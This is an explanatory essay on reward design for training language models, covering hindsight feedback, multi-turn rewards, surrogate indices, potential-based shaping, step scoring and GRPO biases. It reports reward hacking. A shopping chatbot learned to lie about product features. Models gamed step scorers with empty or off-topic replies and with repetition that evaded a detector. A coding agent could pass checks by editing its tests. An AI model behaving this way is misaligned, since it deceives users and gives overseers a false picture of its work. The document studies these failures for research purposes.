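Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of delaying the rating in *RLHS*. They trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers who needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot saw a table of three products and their features, but the shopper could learn the features only by asking. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, decided what to buy and compared pairs of conversations to produce the training data.

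One group of chatbots learned from comparisons made right after the conversation. The other group learned from comparisons made after the larger model had simulated the outcome of the purchase, so the shopper knew whether the product had the required feature. Liang and colleagues call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

They scored the outcomes separately from the ratings. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

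One version of Llama-2-7B trained with immediate feedback received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average outcome score was −0.71. At least 71% of its shoppers must have bought something unsuitable, since no other outcome scores below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, the average outcome score was 0.18.

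Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Outcome score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, but their later ratings differed by more than a point, even though the same people rated the same conversations.

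To explain the difference, let s be the true state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and let z be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is how well things turn out, which depends on z because the conversation affects what the shopper buys. The expected value behind each kind of rating is then

immediate: Σ b(s | z) U(s, z)

hindsight: Σ p(s) U(s, z).

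In the immediate rating, b(s | z) is the shopper's belief about the product, which the chatbot can change by lying. In the hindsight rating, p(s) comes from a simulation that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. Suppose a television is worth 1 to the shopper if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot raises the shopper's belief that it has 8K from 20% to 90%, the shopper's expected value for the television rises from −0.6 to 0.8.

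This only partly passes the granularity test. The rater still reports satisfaction, but the hindsight method changes both what the rater knows and when they give the rating. Asking shoppers again an hour later would achieve little if they still hadn't found out about the resolution.

The delay also has to be long enough for the consequences to appear. Suppose each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and rewards at each step lie within a range of width D. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps beyond the first, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

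γᴺ⁺¹D/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, the largest possible difference between two policies is 10. The error can be as large as 9 if N is 0, 3.1 if N is 10, and 0.05 if N is 50.

### Rewarding a reply for the conversation it leads to

Training a chatbot on ratings of single replies also gives it little incentive to ask questions, because a complete-looking answer usually scores better than a request for more information. In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for code to split a text file into words. The standard model's code also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, neither of which the user wanted. A language model judged this reply more helpful than one that first asked what the user needed.

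Wu and colleagues instead reward a reply according to how the conversation is likely to go afterwards. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for up to w more turns. The reward is the average, over several such continuations, of

task success − length penalty + interactivity.

Task success depends on the final document, program or answer. The penalty discourages long conversations, and a language model scores interactivity.

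They trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared the trained model with the original, and with the original instructed to ask clarifying questions. The table shows one trained version, which learned from ranked pairs of replies. BLEU here measures how much the finished document's wording overlaps with a target article's.

| Task | Original model | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
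| Code (pass rate) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

These baselines had no extra training on the tasks, so the gains don't show how much the longer view mattered. Another experiment, on the document task, comes closer to testing granularity alone, because Wu and colleagues kept all three parts of the reward and changed only w. Looking one to three turns ahead worked better than scoring the reply immediately (w = 0), and longer windows in that range generally did better. The researchers considered two turns a good compromise between performance and computation.

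In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%, but it sometimes asked people to repeat information they had already given. In a separate test, looking further ahead made the model ask for clarification more often, including when it was unnecessary. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

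### Errors in simulated futures

Both methods use language models to predict what happens next, which they can get wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in a simulated outcome matter less if they don't depend on what the chatbot said, since the chatbot then gains nothing by distorting the shopper's beliefs. They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the much smaller model they were training. The average outcome score was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback, so even a fairly poor simulation removed most of the harm.

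That argument doesn't apply to CollabLLM in the same way, because its simulated user has to read the chatbot's reply to respond. A chatbot could learn replies that work on the simulated user but not on people. GPT-4o-mini played the users in both training and the simulated tests, which may inflate the results, as happens when developers evaluate translations with the metric they used to choose them. The results with real writers suggest that much of the improvement is genuine.

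Neither study followed people for long, though a chatbot that encourages someone to leave a job may affect them for years. Liang and colleagues' shoppers were given requirements and learned the result within the same session, and Wu and colleagues' writers worked with the assistant for a single conversation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

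### Waiting for real outcomes

Measuring what happens to real users avoids the simulator's errors but takes time. Sigerson and colleagues gathered industry knowledge at a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They report that on social media, a change in content ranking takes about a month to reach half its final effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%.

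Running a test for longer doesn't always make the result more precise. The uncertainty in a percentage change is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation / mean) / √(number of users).

For most measures, the uncertainty shrinks as a test runs longer and more users enter it. But Kohavi and colleagues found that over 31 days, the standard deviation of sessions per user grew faster than the mean, which cancelled out nearly all the benefit of the extra users. To measure sessions per user more precisely, a company has to put more users into the test each day. Long tests are still useful for detecting delayed effects. After a bug gave Bing users a very bad experience, their behaviour hadn't fully recovered three months later.

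The experts at the workshop largely agreed that short tests seldom show the wrong direction for an effect. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Kohavi and colleagues likewise couldn't find an experiment in which early reactions to a new feature turned a statistically significant effect into a significant one in the opposite direction.

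Reversals are more common when a company changes the quality or relevance of its content. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking, including one that penalised clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, then rose above the comparison group's after three months.

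Making a chatbot more sycophantic also changes its quality, so the Netflix average may be a poor guide to that change. If only 4% of a company's tests involved quality and short tests gave the wrong result for all of them, the overall agreement could still be 96%.

### Estimating long-run effects from short-run measures

Companies can't wait years to make every decision, so some estimate long-run effects with a surrogate index. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records each person's treatment and short-term results. The other comes from past records and contains short-term results and long-term outcomes, but not treatments.

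The past records give the average long-term outcome Y for people with short-term results S and background characteristics X:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

The analyst calculates this index for everyone in the experiment, then estimates the long-run effect as the treated group's average minus the comparison group's, adjusting for any differences in background.

The key assumption is surrogacy, meaning that the treatment and the long-term outcome are independent once S and X are known. Among people with the same short-term results and background, those who received the treatment must do as well in the long run as those who didn't. The two datasets alone can't test this, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. The method also requires comparability, meaning that S and X predict Y in the same way in both datasets. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes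 that these data may vary greatly.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results. They hid the later results for one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to learn how early results predicted later ones. Data from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the programme's long-run effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years.

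The Bing bug shows how the method can fail. Suppose that in past records, each extra weekly session goes with a 3-point higher chance of still using Bing in six months, and each extra query per session with a 2-point higher chance, because keen users search more. A bug that lowers sessions by 0.1 a week and raises queries per session by 0.4 would have an estimated effect of

3 × (−0.1) + 2 × 0.4 = +0.5 points.

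The index rates the bug favourably because it scores frustrated users the same as keen ones. Surrogacy fails, since a user who searches more because of the bug is less likely to stay than an equally active user who is unaffected by it. Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. Adding measures of frustration would help, but *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the index can fail even if the short-term measures capture every way the treatment works. An unrecorded trait, such as how much free time people have, may affect both present and future use, in which case the index gives present use too much weight.

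Evidence from industry is mixed. Two organisations at the workshop reported that effects on their indices correlated closely with real long-term effects. But in a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, methods based on observational data often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues report that the short-term value of the long-term measure, such as daily users this week, is often hard to improve on as a surrogate. They advise learning surrogates from past experiments where possible and checking them against at least a few long experiments.

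Optimising a surrogate can also break the link that made it useful. One participant described a team that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and on day 60, then sends a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement rises, but the users brought back by the notification differ from those in the earlier data. A chatbot trained to raise a surrogate index could break such a link in a similar way, on a much larger scale.

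### When lasting approval is the wrong measure

Measuring over a longer period helps only if people eventually notice the harm. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied over 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used a language model to find conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or writing an entire set of romantic messages. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

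They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values, such as sending a message it wrote and then regretting it. Ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and most of these users showed no regret. A later rating would probably reflect the regret about a sent message, but it could miss a false belief for as long as the user held it.

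These data are observational, and users' expressions of regret often helped to identify the regretted actions, so the low ratings in that group partly reflect how the cases were selected. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

Return visits have a similar weakness. People who return to a search engine have probably found it useful, but people may return to a chatbot because they have come to depend on it. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used the model every day. Their loyalty had lasted for months, which would raise a long-run satisfaction score whether or not the model was good for them.

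This part of the problem fails the granularity test, because approval measured over a longer period is still not a measure of welfare. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add direct tests for sycophancy to its release process and would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good.

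## Rewards for single steps that do not add up to the goal

The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study gave better feedback when they rated the chatbot later. But an agent whose only reward comes at the end of a long task may learn very slowly, because most of its early attempts fail and the reward doesn't distinguish the ones that came close. Developers often add smaller rewards for progress along the way, a practice called reward shaping.

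Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Suppose the agent earns one point for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses none for moving away. If it rides in a circle of radius r and the goal lies outside the circle, its distance from the goal falls by 2r in one part of the lap and rises by 2r in the rest. The agent therefore earns 2r points per lap, or 100 points for a radius of 50 metres, and ends each lap where it started. Riding straight to a goal one kilometre away earns 1,000 points once, so the agent earns more by circling for eleven laps, and it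 can keep circling after that.

If the agent also loses a point for each metre it rides away, the total reward for the lap is 2r − 2r = 0. This passes the granularity test, since the reward still measures the change in distance and only the rule for adding it up has changed. The faulty rule counts max(0, progress) at each step. Peng and colleagues used the same kind of function to stop safe replies from offsetting harmful ones, but here offsetting is correct, because riding a metre backwards undoes a metre of progress.

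### Step rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might say how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ again discounts later steps. Over three steps, the discounted extras add up to

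[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent takes. Without discounting (γ = 1), a loop back to the same state adds zero to the total.

The extra rewards cancel in the same way from any point in the task. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. The extra rewards change this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action, so the actions keep their order. This holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

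Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate this with a track of four positions leading to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move forwards, one step forwards and one back earn −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 point, so the agent can always gain by putting off the goal. Giving the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still adds 3 for a move forwards but subtracts 3 for a move back. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

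*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the discount in the shaping term must match the discount in the return, and that the final potential must be zero. If γ is 0.9 but the designer leaves it out of the shaping term F, a step forwards adds 3 to the return and the step back subtracts 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, so each round trip gains 0.3. If the final potential isn't zero, an agent that fails close to the goal may keep the points it earned for getting there.

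An ideal potential would be the best return the agent can achieve from each state, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task, so Ng and colleagues used rough estimates. In one grid world, moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time, so the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with the number collected. Designers can therefore reward sub-goals safely, provided later deductions eventually cancel the extra reward.

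Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping leads to the same updates throughout learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of Q. This kind of shaping therefore guides what the agent explores first.

### Is this the only safe form?

Ng and colleagues also proved a limited converse. Without assumptions about the environment, any other change to the original reward, except rescaling it by a positive factor, may make a worse policy optimal. *Reward Shaping* explains that their proof relies on an assumption about which transitions the environment allows, and that later work proved a similar result under weaker assumptions.

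Other bonuses can be harmless in some tasks, such as a bonus for moving forwards on a track where the bicycle can't turn round. But a designer who uses one needs a reason to think the agent can't exploit it, and such reasons are hard to give for environments as large as the web.

Giving each bonus only once is safer than giving it repeatedly, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will prefer the best route. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, notes that repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts or delayed endings, and that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which route the agent prefers. For example, if a direct route is worth 10 and a route through the milestone is worth 9, a bonus of 2 raises the worse route's total to 11.

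### Paying for promise instead of progress

A designer who gives the agent a reward of Φ(s) whenever it is in a promising state, instead of rewarding the change in Φ, confuses reward with value. A state's reward is what the agent gets there, while its value also includes the rewards the agent can expect later.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows how badly an agent can do if it treats an instrumental goal as an end and never leaves it. The environment has three states: a common state worth 0, an instrumental goal worth −1 and a terminal goal worth a large amount M. When the agent tries to leave the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, after which it returns to the common state.

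With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on has an average true reward of

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) = 0.97 per step.

Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of 5 at the instrumental goal because that state leads to something good. Under the proxy, an agent that always moves on averages 1.03 per step, while one that stays at the instrumental goal gets 5 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average. This is likely when the agent can't reach the real goal often and can easily return to, or remain in, a state that is only a means to it.

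People can accidentally introduce this error when they compare short clips of behaviour to train a reward model. The algorithm assumes that they judge only what happens in each clip. If they also consider where the behaviour is heading, the learned reward includes some of the value of what comes later. In the extreme case, where people compare single moves from the same state, the theory predicts that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

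In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Being on the ladder was a sign of progress, so it earned reward, and the agent could collect that reward indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

The same distinction matters for reasoning models. To score a step in a solution, developers often have a model finish the solution many times from that point and count how often it gets the right answer. This estimates Q(s, a), the chance of success after taking step a in state s. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much the step changes the expected return, where V(s) is the expected return before the agent chooses a step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that using Q as the reward for each step can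 lead to a worse policy, while using the advantage does not.

In a two-step example, a safe method succeeds 60% of the time, and a hard method always succeeds if the model takes the right second step. But the policy used for scoring always starts with the safe method and would never take that second step.

| Method | True chance of success | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
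| Hard, with the right second step | 100% | 0 + 1 = 1.0 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 |

Summing Q counts the safe method's 60% twice and ranks that method first. The hard method's advantages add up to 0.4, which is its improvement over the scoring policy. This is potential-based shaping again, because the advantage equals the true reward plus the expected change in V, with V as the potential Φ.

In practice, developers have to estimate advantages. Jia and colleagues' bound on the resulting loss grows with the number of steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also cites experiments in which agents performed poorly when the learned reward only approximated the optimal advantage.

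### Scoring the steps of a solution

Training on mathematics problems often uses an outcome reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a ten-step solution fails, the outcome doesn't show which step caused the failure. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that some methods that learn step scores from outcomes give every step equal credit, even if only one was responsible. A process reward scores each step separately, often with a model trained on human labels.

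Process rewards are a direct application of potential-based shaping only if the scores are differences in a potential. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats them as one and describes them as harder to hack. But a model that judges whether each step is correct gives a positive score to every additional correct step, even one that gets no closer to an answer, so the scores can accumulate as they did for the bicycle.

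*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens in practice. The researchers trained a scorer on PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions with individual steps marked by people as correct or incorrect. The scorer was good at choosing among finished answers. On the MATH benchmark, another model answered 42.4% of questions correctly with one try and 57.4% when it gave its most common answer from 1,024 tries. Using the scorer to choose among the 1,024 answers raised accuracy to 62.6%.

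When researchers use such scorers to choose an answer, they usually judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step. This makes sense because one mistake can invalidate a proof. But in standard reinforcement learning, a step's return is the sum of its own score and all later scores, possibly discounted.

When the step rewards were summed, the model learned to "think" without solving the problem. Opening steps that restated the question or made a plan tended to get high scores, while attempts at the solution could get low ones. In one nine-step response with a wrong answer, the three thinking steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. Training therefore made those steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely.

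### The sum and the minimum

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with their minimum. Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its return, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get a return of zero because they can't change the minimum.

Here is an invented response with four steps, without discounting or the usual subtraction of a baseline:

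| Step | Score | Return under the sum | Return under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the problem | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| 2. Make a plan | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 3. Calculate wrongly | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 4. Give a wrong answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The sum encourages the first step even though the response fails. The minimum discourages all three steps that led to the error.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues kept the sum but first multiplied each score rᵢ by a weight:

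rᵢ* = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T).

This resembles a softmax, but gives the largest weight to the lowest score. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and the others fall to zero. At T = 0.1, the value used in their experiments, the third step in the table gets over 99% of the weight. The transformed scores add up to returns of about −0.70 for each of the first three steps and −0.001 for the last, almost the same as with the exact minimum.

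The minimum also keeps returns within the range of a single score, while a sum can grow with every added step. However, it still doesn't require an answer:

| Response | Scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 0.9, 0.8, −0.7, −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Planning only | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

Both rules rank the planning first. Under the minimum, more planning does not raise the reward, but a model can still do well by avoiding any step that might get a low score. The minimum should therefore reduce the hacking but not end it.

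### Results and remaining hacks

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five benchmarks, including AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. "Verifiable rewards" are based on whether the final answer matches a known one.

| Training | Average score | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 47.5% |
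| Step scores, summed | about 30% after 80 steps | |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% | 60.0% |
| Verifiable rewards only | 48.3% | 60.0% |
| Minimum, plus verifiable rewards on 10% of problems | 53.3% | 82.5% |

Training collapsed at step 25 with the sum, whether or not the model also received verifiable rewards, but stayed stable for over 200 steps with the minimum. On one benchmark, MATH-500, the minimum matched the accuracy of verifiable rewards in about 30% as many training steps.

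The gap between 82.5% and the 60% from step scores alone is only nine correct answers, and the three successful methods' averages across the other four benchmarks are within a point of one another. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which favours lucky checkpoints. Still, the mixed rewards had the highest average on all three models, and the collapse under the sum is far too large to explain by chance.

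Other hacks appeared during training:

| What the model did | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote one enormous step | The baseline penalised responses with more steps | Compute the baseline per token |
| Replied "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing | The scorer couldn't tell that no solution would follow | Add some verifiable rewards |
| Repeated itself at length | The answer checker accepted long, repetitive responses as correct | None found |

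The one-step responses had a separate granularity problem, because the baseline was an average over steps. A loss computed per token can create other length biases. The empty replies appeared in every run that used only step scores, even with the minimum. In one such run, the step-based reward rose sharply at training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell. The scorer processes text from left to right, so its score for a polite opening doesn't account for the response ending there.

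The repetition appeared in a run with doubled step scores and some verifiable rewards. The collapse came only five training steps after the first signs. Cheng and colleagues tried treating repetitive responses as wrong, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

This case therefore passes the granularity test only in part. Both rules use the same scorer, and changing the rule prevented the early collapse. But taking the minimum changes both which steps get the blame and how large the returns can be, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. And if the scorer gave an empty reply a higher score than an honest attempt, no way of combining the scores could correct that error.

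### Are outcome rewards enough?

Given the trouble step scores cause, developers might prefer to reward only outcomes. Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this needs only moderately more data than rewarding steps, although the usual objection is that it needs far more.

An agent can infer the relative value of steps from totals. For example, it might first choose A or B, then C or D. A followed by C earns 5 in total, A followed by D earns 3, and B followed by C earns 4. D must then be worth 2 less than C, and B 1 less than A, so B followed by D should earn 2, although the agent has never tried it. The totals determine which sequence is best but not each step's reward, since adding a point to both first choices and subtracting one from both second choices would leave every total unchanged.

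The calculation assumes that a step is worth the same regardless of the steps around it. Goodman's method for estimating individual behaviour from district totals needed a similar assumption of constancy. Jia and colleagues let a step's reward depend on the current state, but this requires the state to contain everything relevant about the past.

They consider n attempts of H steps each, with only the total reward recorded. The algorithm chooses the step-reward function whose sums best match the totals, by least squares. For any policy, the error in its estimated value is then, leaving out a constant factor, at most

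H^(3/2) × √(C log(N/δ)/n).

N is the number of reward functions considered, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the highest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the policy that collected the data did.

C compares single steps, not whole attempts. Suppose the data come from choosing between two actions by coin toss at each of 20 steps. Any given sequence of actions then has a chance of about one in a million. But if the state records only which step the agent has reached, each action occurs half the time, so C is at most 2. Errors in the step rewards could cancel within a total, but many different attempts pass through the same states, so large errors before or after a state would usually show up as errors in some of the totals.

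The result holds only if the true reward function is among the candidates and the data come from a fixed policy, whereas Cheng and colleagues' models kept generating new solutions as they learned. The bound also grows with H. For tasks ten times as long, the same guarantee needs about 1,000 times as many attempts in the worst case.

Coverage is a particular problem for language models. If the state is the whole text so far, few attempts pass through the same state, and C can be as large as the ratio for whole attempts. Outcome supervision may then be little worse than process supervision only because neither has a useful guarantee.

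The theorem is consistent with the faster learning that Cheng and colleagues observed. Their scorer added information from human labels, and they counted training steps, not the minimum amount of data any algorithm would need. Jia and colleagues also assume that the step rewards are correct and add up to the true goal, but the sum of Cheng and colleagues' step scores did not match that goal. The theorem still weakens the case for paying people to label every step, because part of the advantage of process rewards may come from inefficient algorithms for learning from outcomes.

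### Step rewards for agents

Agents that use tools or browse the web may take many turns before anyone can judge the result, so much of the 2026 research is on better step rewards. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys methods that score each turn. One of them, ITPO, derives turn rewards from final outcomes. In tutoring and recommendation tasks, it was competitive with models trained to evaluate turns and needed much less computation.

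*HISR* (2026) argues that turn-level rewards can be too fine-grained to assign credit reliably, and instead assigns rewards to longer segments that correspond to sub-goals. This makes sense for an agent that opens a drawer, looks inside and closes it again, since each turn means little on its own. But the segments need sensible boundaries, and HISR relies on another language model to draw them. HISR also tends to give later segments high rewards.

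A general-purpose model can also judge each step without special training. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) adds such judgements to the advantage that the agent's training algorithm computes from outcomes. It cites evidence that trained step scorers do worse than prompted language models on material unlike their training data. Prompted models may therefore give better scores, but even accurate scores need not sum to zero when the agent loops back to an earlier state. An agent that repeats a sensible step, such as checking a file it has already checked, could still be rewarded each time unless the judge detects the repetition.

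*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) argues that any system using a language model's feedback as a reward should either put that reward in potential-based form or explain why not. For an agent, the language model would estimate how close the whole task is to completion before and after each step, and the reward would be the difference. Any extra reward from an overestimate is temporary, because the agent loses it when the estimate falls or the task ends. A bad estimate can still slow learning or send the agent in the wrong direction for a while.

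Caution about adding rewards for single steps seems justified. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added shaping reward gives the agent something else to exploit. *HarnessMDP* (2026) trains a controller for the software around a language-model agent. The paper proves that potential-based rewards preserve the best policy and that rewards for particular patterns of action can change it. In its experiments, though, it sets every potential to zero and rewards only the quality of the final result.

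Potential-based shaping also preserves faults in the final reward. If a coding agent's final reward depends on passing a set of tests, and the agent can pass them by editing the tests, cheating is rewarded just as much after shaping as before.

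## One reward per response and a loss computed per token

Rewarding only the final answer avoids the problems with step scores, but the training algorithm still has to turn one reward into changes to thousands of token probabilities. Many developers do this with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO gives each response one reward but computes its loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, from a separate term for each token. The way it averages those terms favours some response lengths over others, even if the reward doesn't depend on length.

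### How GRPO works

For each question, the model writes a group of G responses. A checker gives each one an outcome reward R, usually 1 or 0. The advantage of response i compares its reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

If one response in four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO applies each response's advantage to every token in that response. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to estimate a separate advantage for each token, which takes a lot of memory and computation.

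Developers usually generate a large batch of responses, split it into mini-batches and update the model after each one. By the last mini-batch, the model differs from the version that wrote the responses. GRPO corrects for this with an importance ratio for each token:

w = (token's probability under the current model) / (its probability under the old model).

Both probabilities are conditional on the question and the preceding tokens. GRPO also clips the ratio to keep updates small. Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.2, and a token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, a ratio of 1.3. If the token belongs to a correct response, the token has no further effect on the update. If it belongs to a wrong response, training still pushes its probability down.

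Putting these parts together, GRPO maximises

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min(wᵢₜAᵢ, clip(wᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ),

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and ε sets the clipping limits.

### Why dividing by length changes the goal

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) showed that the factor 1/|oᵢ| causes the problem. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. If the model hasn't changed since it wrote them, all the ratios are 1, so each token has a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one.

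This can look fair because each answer's weights add up to −1. But a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The gradient of the expected reward (the direction of change that raises it fastest) is therefore the average over responses of

Aᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(token t),

where π is the model's probability for the token and A is the reward minus the group mean. Nothing in this formula divides by length. Adding the division has the same effect as keeping the correct formula and changing the two advantages to −0.01 and −0.001. GRPO therefore treats the short wrong answer as ten times as bad as the long one, and a model that often fails on a question can reduce its penalty by failing at greater length. For correct answers the sign reverses, so the division favours short ones. More data wouldn't remove this bias, because it is in the objective.

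DeepSeek's R1-Zero model wrote longer and longer responses during training, which many people took as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain part of the growth. They also found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length, and dividing by a constant only rescales the loss.

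The bias can affect more than verbosity. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes training a vision model to find objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have a positive advantage, and dividing by length gave their tokens extra weight. This pushed the model towards reporting fewer objects.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO has another bias because it divides each question's advantages by the standard deviation of that question's rewards. With 16 responses, the standard deviation is 0.5 if eight are correct, but 0.24 if only one is correct or only one is wrong. Questions that hard or that easy therefore get about twice the weight of a question the model answers correctly half the time.

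For large groups, one can work out what this makes GRPO maximise. Let p be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing the gradient of p by it gives the gradient of

2 arcsin(√p).

Suppose training raises the success rate on one question from 1% to 2% and lowers it on another from 50% to 47%. The new score rises by 0.083 on the first question and falls by 0.060 on the second, so the change improves GRPO's objective even though the average success rate falls by one percentage point. The pair of objectives is therefore hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition.

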